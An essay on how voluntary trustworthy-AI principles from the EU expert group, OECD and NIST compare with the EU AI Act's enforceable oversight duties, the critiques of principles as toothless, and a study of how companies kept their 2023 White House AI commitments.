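# From trustworthy-AI principles to enforceable control of AI risks

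## What trustworthiness requirements ask for and what control adds

Governments, companies and expert groups use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that meets a published list of qualities, usually including safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. Each quality is a trustworthiness requirement. The lists multiplied from about 2018, and most were voluntary, so a company could publicly adopt one and no authority could make it comply. Critics doubt that such lists reduce risk by themselves. They want enforceable control, meaning a duty or limit that someone outside the company can check and impose against the company's wishes.

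### Three lists and their authors

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Its 52 members came from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and academia, according to *EU ethics guidelines published*, a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder sat on the group. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and issued its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are for "AI practitioners", the people and organisations, other than consumers, that develop, deploy or use AI.

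Plenty of ethical principles already existed by then. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, mentions efforts in Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai as well as several private ones. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group, explains that this abundance left organisations in the EU unsure which rules to follow. The group therefore worked from the abstract towards the concrete. It began with four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), derived seven requirements from them, and then turned each requirement into questions for practitioners. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the seven, which in substance are these:

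- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone supervises the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: those responsible protect personal data and look after the quality of data and access to it.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand the system's decisions, and they know when they are dealing with a machine.
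- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities, and those it affects have a part in its development.
- Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider sustainability and the effects on society, including future generations.
- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, assessors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

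A month later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states, adopted its own list in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An informal group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities had done the preparatory work in four meetings. The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five policy recommendations for governments. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles by the time of the 2024 revision.

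The American list came later and is more technical. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations to use voluntarily. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The rest of the framework describes how an organisation should manage its risks, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is now revising the framework.

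The three lists cover much the same ground, though their authors divided it differently.

| Subject | Expert group (2019) | NIST (2023) | OECD (2019, revised 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A requirement of its own | One of several practices under "safe" | A safeguard under human rights; override and repair under safety |
| Accuracy and reliability | Part of technical robustness | The base for every other characteristic | Part of robustness |
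| Explanation | Part of transparency | Separate from transparency | Joined with transparency |
| Privacy | Joined with data governance | A characteristic of its own | Part of human rights and democratic values |
| Fairness | A requirement of its own | A characteristic of its own | Part of human rights and democratic values |
| Society and environment | A requirement of its own | No separate characteristic | The opening principle |
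| Accountability | Includes audit and redress | Joined with transparency | Includes traceability and risk management |

Some of these differences are only in how the requirements are categorized. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, a review that draws on 183 publications, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) judged that the frameworks differ in wording but share the expert group's four principles, and condensed the field into six requirements. In *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) still build on the expert group's seven requirements from 2019, and treat the OECD and NIST texts and a UNESCO recommendation as part of the same tradition.

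The frameworks differ in substance on human oversight. The expert group lists it first. NIST mentions the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system, but only as one practical approach to safety alongside simulation and monitoring, so a company reporting under NIST's seven headings has no heading for who can overrule the system. In 2024 the OECD added its most direct language on the subject, saying that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system safely if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

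NIST is more candid about conflicts between the characteristics. A developer may have to give up some privacy to make a system interpretable, and privacy techniques can lower accuracy when data are sparse. NIST leaves the choice of metrics, and of "the precise threshold values for those metrics", to human judgment. This is sensible for a framework that has to serve both a hospital and a film-recommendation service, but it also means that two companies can set very different thresholds for the same characteristic and both say they follow the framework.

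### Four questions that test a requirement

Whether a requirement amounts to enforceable control depends on what exactly the company must do, who outside the company can check compliance, who can stop the company's conduct, and what penalty a breach carries.

A good answer to one of these questions does not make up for a missing answer to another. An inspector who finds something alarming can do little if no rule forbids it. Without inspection, even a precise rule depends on the company's word that it is complying. If an inspector can see a breach but cannot halt it, the harm continues during the legal dispute. And if a breach carries no penalty, a company may reasonably wait to be caught before it complies.

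On human oversight, the European Commission's summary of the 2019 guidelines calls for "proper oversight mechanisms" and offers three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Kowald and colleagues give an example of each. With a human in the loop, a physician reviews every diagnosis the system suggests and makes the decision. With a human on the loop, a remote operator watches an autonomous vehicle and steps in only in an emergency. Human-in-command refers to broader decisions about when and how to use a system. These approaches involve very different amounts of supervision. A bank could claim to have oversight whether a clerk approves each loan refusal or one engineer watches a dashboard covering thousands of them.

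Companies check themselves using the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a self-assessment checklist that the expert group issued in final form in July 2020. Only a company's own management can stop conduct that breaches the guidelines. The guidelines set no penalty for a breach, although other laws still apply and customers may leave. Smuha writes that the group's members offered practical tools because they wanted to keep adherence to guidelines that were "by nature 'voluntary' only" from becoming an empty public-relations exercise. These tools help companies that want to comply, but they don't give anyone the power to compel the rest.

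The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, made oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and systems in certain products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I). The Act divides the duty between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

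The provider's part stands in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of July 2026. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
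- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decline to use the system;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

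Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Without this requirement, a deployer could get around the provider's duty by buying a system with a stop button and assigning oversight to someone who is not allowed to use it.

This is a much fuller account of what a company must do, but it still leaves room for dispute. Overseers must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and deployers remain free to organise their own staff. Neither article sets how many cases one person may supervise or how much time a reviewer must have for each.

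The Act gives outsiders a role in checking. Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months, report serious incidents immediately, and cooperate with the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. An authority can therefore ask for a record the system made at the time, rather than having to rely on the deployer's later account.

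The deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The national authority can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system.

*Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, caps fines for breaching a provider's or deployer's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. Each member state decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies, which matters when the deployer is a police force or a welfare office.

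No company yet faces such a fine over human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new starting dates as December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I. The European Commission's proposal for the amendments pointed to delays in designating national authorities and a lack of harmonised technical standards.

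### Two things called control

The word "control" has two meanings in this debate, and writers easily switch between them. It can mean an operator's control of an AI system, which covers the technical and organisational means to notice that the system is failing and to correct, override or remove it. A stop button is an example of this system-level control. The word can also mean outsiders' control of the company that develops or runs the system, such as an order to withdraw a product.

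Technical control of an AI system and legal control of its developer can each exist without the other. A developer that no one can compel might build an excellent shutdown mechanism and decline to use it because the product is profitable. A regulator might have every legal power over a developer that has already published its model for anyone to download. The developer can obey an order to withdraw the model but still have no way to recall the copies.

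The published lists, including the OECD's language on overriding and decommissioning, mostly concern an operator's control of a system. But the line between this and outside supervision of organizations is not always clear. Kowald and colleagues give the example of regulators setting ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare as human-in-command, though this has more to do with supervising hospitals and manufacturers than with operating a machine. Article 14 deliberately combines the two kinds of control. The law gives outsiders power over the provider, which they use to make the provider build in ways to control the system.

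### Between a promise and a law

Commitments can fall between voluntary and binding, as the OECD's legal instruments show. Its Decisions bind every member state that did not abstain. Its Recommendations, including the one on AI, have no legal force, but a government that adheres to one makes a political commitment, and other members expect it to do its best to implement it. This pressure is weak, but stronger than the pressure on a company that praises a set of principles on its website.

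Contracts come closer to enforceable control. Suppose a hospital buys diagnostic software under a contract that requires that a doctor be able to overrule every result, lets the hospital inspect the logs, and lets it suspend the software and get its money back if the supplier falls short. All four questions then have answers, without any new legislation. Public procurement works the same way on a larger scale, since a government that buys a lot of software can make such terms a condition of sale. But a contract protects those who sign it, and the patient usually isn't one of them. A small buyer may also have to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers, and a company that doesn't want government business can ignore the government's conditions.

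The AI Act generally requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give, but it leaves the wording to them. The Act also provides for model terms, which the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* describes as voluntary and free of charge. The 2026 amendments added breaches of the underlying duty to the offences that can bring a fine.

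Technical standards are harder to classify as voluntary or binding. Engineers and companies write them in private or semi-private bodies, and nobody has to follow them. But once the EU has recognised a standard as matching a legal requirement, a company that follows it is presumed to meet that requirement, while one that doesn't must show compliance by other means. Most companies will follow the standard, so the people who write it have considerable influence over what the law requires in practice.

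The expert group's seven requirements now fall at several points on this scale. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's preamble, describes all seven as "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends them as a basis for codes of conduct, voluntary best practices and standards. The Act also imposes binding duties on high-risk systems that correspond to some of the seven, including human oversight, data governance, transparency and technical robustness. Environmental sustainability remains largely a subject for voluntary codes.

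## The argument that principles are not enough

Academics began criticizing the lists soon after they were published. Most critics share the values on the lists but doubt that publishing them changes what companies build. Their argument has six premises. The principles are too vague to decide actual cases. They conflict, and no rule settles which should give way. Companies judge their own compliance. Those that fall short face no consequences. Competition may even reward them. Finally, debates about principles give legislators a reason to delay legislation.

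Two papers from 2019 contain most of this argument. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt (2019) cites a count of at least 84 initiatives that had issued principles. He compares AI development with medicine, which also works from a few broad principles but has four things that AI development lacks: a common aim, with a legal duty to put the patient first; a long professional history; tested ways of turning principles into practice; and bodies that can hold a practitioner to account. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of guidelines and asked whether they influence decisions in AI development. His short answer was "No, most often not."

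### Vague terms and competing values

Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people sincerely disagree about what these concepts require. A committee can therefore adopt fairness as a principle and still disagree about what is fair in a given case.

Some of the disagreement is mathematical. Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag people it may have overpaid. There are two groups of 1,000 claimants, and the office has overpaid 100 people in the first and 50 in the second. In both groups the software finds 80% of the overpaid people, and half of its flags are correct. By those two measures it treats the groups alike. But it wrongly flags 80 of the 900 correctly paid people in the first group (8.9%) and 40 of the 950 in the second (4.2%), so a correctly paid claimant in the first group is about twice as likely to face a needless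 investigation. As long as the software wrongly flags anyone and the groups have different rates of overpayment, nobody can equalise all three measures at once. A requirement to avoid unfair bias doesn't specify which measure the office should allow to differ.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, adds that vague terms suit companies. "Sustainability" is vague enough that the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. A company can design its product first and then choose a definition that the product satisfies.

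One reply is that principles must be vague to last. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, regulators can still control it but know too little about the harm it will do. By the time they know, control is slow and costly. In 1906, for example, a British Royal Commission studied the dangers of the motor car and worried mostly about dust. Broad principles don't depend on predicting specific harms. The first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, and legislators had to add one during the negotiations, whereas a principle of safety already covered those models. The principles have been slow to change, though. The OECD took five years to revise its list, and the expert group's seven requirements have not changed since 2019.

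The law also uses vague terms, such as "reasonable care", and courts have made them usable case by case. Mittelstadt's own comparison with medicine supports the same point. Doctors rarely consult the four principles of medical ethics at the bedside, because ethics committees, professional boards and precedents have already turned them into policies for particular situations. So the premise holds only in a narrower form. An institution can use a vague principle to decide cases if it has the authority to interpret it, but a voluntary list comes with no such institution.

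The premise about conflicts is weaker, although principles do conflict. For example, the welfare office has to record claimants' ethnicity to check whether its software treats ethnic groups equally, which serves fairness but reduces their privacy. Mittelstadt observes that no universally accepted ranking of principles exists to settle such conflicts. But medicine has no fixed ranking either, and judges regularly balance one right against another. A strict ranking could do harm, because if privacy always came first, the office could never check for discrimination. Here too, the critics' real complaint is that the company itself does the balancing.

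### Who judges, and what follows a breach

In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review whether its projects followed its AI principles. Munn points out that the council would have had no power to veto or halt a project. Google disbanded it soon afterwards.

Defenders of self-assessment can point to what insiders know. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges that critics have called AI principles vague, but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal audits. The company's auditors work out how a system could fail to meet each principle, then investigate before the company deploys it. They can see data and code that outsiders can't, and they can act while the system is still easy to change. Principles are useful for these audits, but managers decide whether to commission them and what to do about the findings, so principles are still not enough when the safer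 choice would cost the company a lot of money.

Mittelstadt again contrasts AI with medicine, this time on penalties. A negligent doctor can lose their licence, and the patient can sue. The two largest professional associations in computing, the ACM and the IEEE, can expel a member, but in most countries a programmer needs no licence and can keep working. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as facial recognition for the police.

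Chesterman's analysis offers a good reply to the critics' claim that nothing follows a breach of principles. Principles of accountability, non-discrimination and privacy largely tell companies to obey laws that most jurisdictions already have, and the principle of safety overlaps with product liability. An employer whose hiring software discriminates against women may therefore face a penalty, whatever it promises on its ethics page. But that penalty comes from the law rather than the principles, and the reply doesn't cover human control and transparency, the two principles that Chesterman thinks could go beyond existing law.

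Courts might also give principles some legal force in negligence cases, where the court asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person in its position would have taken. A widely adopted list of principles could be evidence of what competent developers consider necessary, especially against a company that had publicly endorsed it. This idea is plausible but still largely theoretical. Mittelstadt notes that software engineering lacks a well-defined professional standard of care, and a detailed testing procedure would help a judge more than an instruction to be transparent. There is also a constitutional concern, because a court that took its standard from an industry code would give the industry part of the law's role in weighing the interests of individuals and society. *An Outline on the Legal Enforceability of «Ethical» AI Principles* treats the spread of "ethical" programmes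 as a possible sign that the law is losing that role.

### Whether a code changes developers' decisions

Even without penalties, principles might guide conscientious staff. A code can help employees think about a problem before it arises and give them a reason to refuse an instruction.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the other group that it was built on the ACM's code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most of them based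 on dilemmas that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, among either students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics would have built test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't.

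Hagendorff reports the finding as showing that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero". The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, for several reasons:

- The control group had also heard that the company valued strong ethics, so the researchers compared a specific ethical prompt with a general one.
- The groups were small. In a scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of the others, and even this gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.
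- Participants said what they would do in an imaginary job, where they had no manager or deadline and nobody enforced the code.

Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that helps explain why. Merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but a code did have an effect when the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

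Later work suggests something similar, though it tests the question less directly. Munn describes interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI. All the interviewees said that ethics mattered, but none said their development practices took it into account. A paper by Jan Gogoll and colleagues, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues on theoretical grounds that codes of conduct can barely guide software developers' ethical decisions.

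In the McNamara experiment, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would build the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the story were significantly more willing to build it (p = .013). The researchers didn't assign anyone to know the story, so the students who knew it may have differed in other ways, but it is possible that a remembered scandal influences people more than a code of ethics does.

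Conscientious employees can change a company's course. Hagendorff mentions that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military AI project, after its employees protested. But Google published its AI principles only after those protests, so the case is better evidence that employees influence a company than that published principles do.

### Competition

Suppose two companies would each need three months to test a new product thoroughly. If both test, neither falls behind, but if one skips the tests, it reaches customers first and puts the other at a disadvantage. Both companies may prefer that everyone tests, but a voluntary principle gives neither of them much reason to expect the other to do it. A law that binds both gives them that reason.

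Hagendorff thinks that speed often decides who wins in the AI industry, that skipping ethical questions is the easiest path, and that companies seldom give engineers the training or standing to raise them. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". Rivalry between states adds to the pressure, because a government that fears losing a race may treat safeguards as obstacles. Mittelstadt stresses that consulting the people a system will affect, or placing an ethicist in the development team, takes time and money. Private developers also have no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first in medicine.

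However, careful companies can win business. A bank or a hospital has good reason to avoid a supplier with a record of failures, and a scandal can cost more than the testing would have. Mittelstadt accepts that reputation matters, but only while the public is paying attention. Reputation is also a weak incentive when buyers can't see that a company has cut corners, or when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. In those conditions the premise is convincing, although Hagendorff supports it more with sociological theory than with measurements.

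The same pressure can weaken laws. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) quotes a warning about "ethics shopping", in which companies move the development or use of AI to regions with lower standards. A strict national law may also give companies a reason to move, since they can't stay and ignore it as they could a voluntary list.

### Ethics washing and the delay of law

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, sat on the EU's High-Level Expert Group and became its best-known internal critic. In his slides, he defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Under this definition, a debate that delays a law counts as ethics washing only if somebody intended the delay.

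Metzinger's main evidence was the group's treatment of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft them. The two held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry representatives pressed to have the term removed, and the final guidelines contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". They refer instead to tensions between principles, which practitioners should weigh and document. Companies held 23 of the group's 52 seats, or 26 counting their lobbying associations, while the group had only four ethics experts.

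In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out. Some of the pressure for deletions came from academics rather than industry. According to Klöver and Fanta, group members Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if a section on the long-term risks of AI stayed in.

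Klöver and Fanta also describe a delay in the group's second task, which was to recommend how the EU should regulate AI. The group paused those discussions in November 2018 because it feared it would miss the deadline for the guidelines, and it had not resumed them when the guidelines appeared in April 2019. This gave more time to Digitaleurope, a lobbying association that saw little need for stricter laws. But the reported reason for the pause was the deadline, which does not show the intent included in Metzinger's definition.

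The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. A draft law followed in 2021, and eventually the AI Act in 2024, which included several of the red lines in some form. The Act bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It doesn't cover military systems. The guidelines therefore did not prevent a law, and they supplied part of its content. It is impossible to say whether the law would have come sooner without them.

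Floridi, who stayed in the group, later developed the most detailed account of when declarations help and when they get in the way. *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (Floridi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of soft law, or non-binding norms: "iterative" soft law, which leads towards binding rules, and "substitutive" soft law, which takes their place. As examples of the iterative kind, decades of non-binding frameworks preceded the EU's data protection regulation, and the AI Act drew on the expert group's work. Floridi considers most international AI declarations substitutive, from the one that 28 governments signed at Bletchley in November 2023 to the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which 88 countries and international organisations adopted.

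He compares the result to monetary inflation because each declaration does less to change behaviour as declarations multiply without enforcement. He argues that such declarations leave people worse off than having none, an effect he calls the "governance illusion". The public sees summits and assumes that somebody is in charge. Campaigners know better but use up their limited time on drafting panels, and politicians can answer demands for a law by saying that governance is already under way.

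Floridi offers four signs that a declaration may lead somewhere:

- It has an expiry date or a review mechanism.
- It describes itself as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable.
- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

He classifies the UNESCO recommendation and the summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi as substitutive. He sees the OECD principles as the only arguable exception, because the OECD already had a system of peer review.

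The signs are useful for questioning a draft but less reliable as predictions. The expert group's guidelines came with a pilot phase for gathering feedback, but they contained no timetable for a law and imposed no reporting duties, and Floridi still counts them among the successes. Some of his examples are also weaker than they look. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an unlawful method of averaging incomes to claim back welfare payments, was running years before the country published its AI ethics principles in 2019. Those principles could hardly have given its victims a false sense of security, although Floridi says the scheme took place in a jurisdiction that had adopted such principles. The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI, another of his examples, ended when a court found in 2020 that it breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which supports his case for binding law more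 than his claim that declarations do harm. The premise about delay is therefore true of only some declarations.

### From "not enough" to "useless"

The argument's strongest premises are that companies judge themselves and that a voluntary list adds no penalty. Together they are almost enough to establish Mittelstadt's conclusion that principles alone guarantee nothing, because a company that can ignore a principle without penalty will follow it only while it wants to. Competition helps explain why a company may stop wanting to. The vagueness of principles and the conflicts between them matter less, since working legal systems have both problems too.

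Munn goes further and concludes that the principles are useless and even dangerous, because they divert money and people from more effective work. Whether they do depends on what those people would otherwise have done. Some might have pushed for laws or audits, but a company's communications department probably would not have.

The principles have also been useful in ways that Munn's argument doesn't refute. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) review tools for putting AI ethics into practice. They describe a wide gap between principles and practice, but think that designing AI together would be harder without a common framework. In *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020) argue that ethics has teeth, but that the field's reliance on lists of principles leaves it open to manipulation, particularly by industry, and that using it as a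 substitute for law invites abuse. Segerdahl, a research ethicist at Uppsala University, takes up their idea that ethics should renew people's ability to see what is new. He adds that this means questioning one's own professional framework, which neither a checklist nor a statute can do.

### Trust and reliance

Metzinger raised a separate objection to the word "trustworthy". He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that robust AI would make an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically. In his view, the phrase served to develop future markets, and the ethics debates around it were decoration for a large investment strategy.

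Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on a lift, and if it breaks down they are annoyed. They may feel betrayed if a friend breaks a promise, because they had counted on the friend to consider their interests. On this view, an AI system is something to rely on, like the lift, and calling it trustworthy mistakes what kind of thing it is.

The objection has less force against trusting a company, because a company can make a promise, its managers can knowingly break it, and customers can sensibly feel betrayed. Trust in a company is therefore coherent, but it may still be unwise. Mittelstadt argues that users can't count on developers to act in their best interests, because private developers owe their main legal duties to shareholders.

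The expert group's guidelines address the conceptual objection by applying "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. Computer scientists have also long used the word for machines that are reliable, safe and secure. In these senses, the phrase "trustworthy AI" is imprecise but meaningful.

The computer security rule "never trust, always verify" gives engineers an alternative to trust. Under this approach, called zero trust, a network keeps checking every user's identity and permissions, even if the user is already inside. Tidjon and Khomh (2022) apply the idea to AI in *Never trust, always verify*. They start from a standard definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. By this definition, enforceable control reduces how much trust people need.

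Zero trust doesn't entirely remove the need for trust. Constant checking costs money, and somebody has to do it. Patients can't check diagnostic software themselves, so they depend on the hospital and the regulator to inspect it. Zero trust moves their trust from the developer to the inspector, which is an improvement if the inspector is competent and independent.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Mittelstadt made a related criticism of the AI Act while it was still a draft. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, they argue that the EU conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, sets requirements for the riskier ones, and treats those that meet the requirements as trustworthy. But legislators and experts decide which risks are acceptable, whereas trust is an attitude of the people a system affects, and it depends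 on many other things, including their experience of the institution that uses the system. A claimant whom a welfare office has treated badly may reasonably distrust its software even if it complies fully with the Act. People may also trust a system more than they should.

The best defence of the Act is that legislators were right to regulate risks, because a law can limit them but can't order people to feel trust. Calling a system "trustworthy" still matters if it changes how people behave. Article 14 requires providers to help human overseers stay alert to automation bias, and a clerk who has heard that the software is officially "trustworthy" has one more reason to stop checking its output.

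## How voluntary commitments have fared

If the critics are right, companies will keep a promise while doing so is easy and neglect or rewrite it when it becomes a burden. Several rounds of promises are now old enough to check, and the best documented are those that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the three-page text, the companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments have outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded while leaving the commitments in place.

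*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company earned a point for each indicator if it had published adequate evidence by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count, so each company could influence its score by deciding what to publish. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

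The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with four points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks or other signs of origin for AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reports on capabilities, limitations and risks | 64% |
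| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its dangers) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The average score for watermarking overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and most of those got full marks for having nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. If watermarking is excluded, the overall average drops to about 47%.

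Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results, and either average is the lowest for any commitment. The averages differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points available, and at least ten companies earned none.

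The pattern partly fits the critics' prediction. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk in the commitments, or that they shared non-public information with the US government. But no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which can't be very expensive, so cost alone doesn't explain the results.

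### What a low score proves

A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights carefully, publish nothing about it and score zero. It might have a good reason for not publishing, because details of its security could help a thief. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published something.

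Scores for outside reporting were low, with eight of the 16 companies at zero. This is harder to excuse, because a reward for finding weaknesses works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to advertise it.

The commitments were also narrower than their headlines. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, so a company that had built nothing more powerful since signing could score badly without breaking its commitments. Some signatories hardly developed models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

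High scores can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies assessed themselves even more generously. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme towards the commitment on outside reporting without saying that the programme covered its AI systems.

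It is also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies did, because there is no comparison with what they would have done without signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. The forum may help its members comply, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the text better. If so, those companies mostly promised what they were already doing.

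The study shows that, 17 months after the first signatures, a careful reader of the companies' own publications could confirm only about half of what they had promised. This doesn't prove that the companies broke the other half, but it strongly supports the critics' complaint that companies judge themselves.

### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

The next large round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set risk thresholds, which are levels of risk or capability at which the company must take a specified action. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

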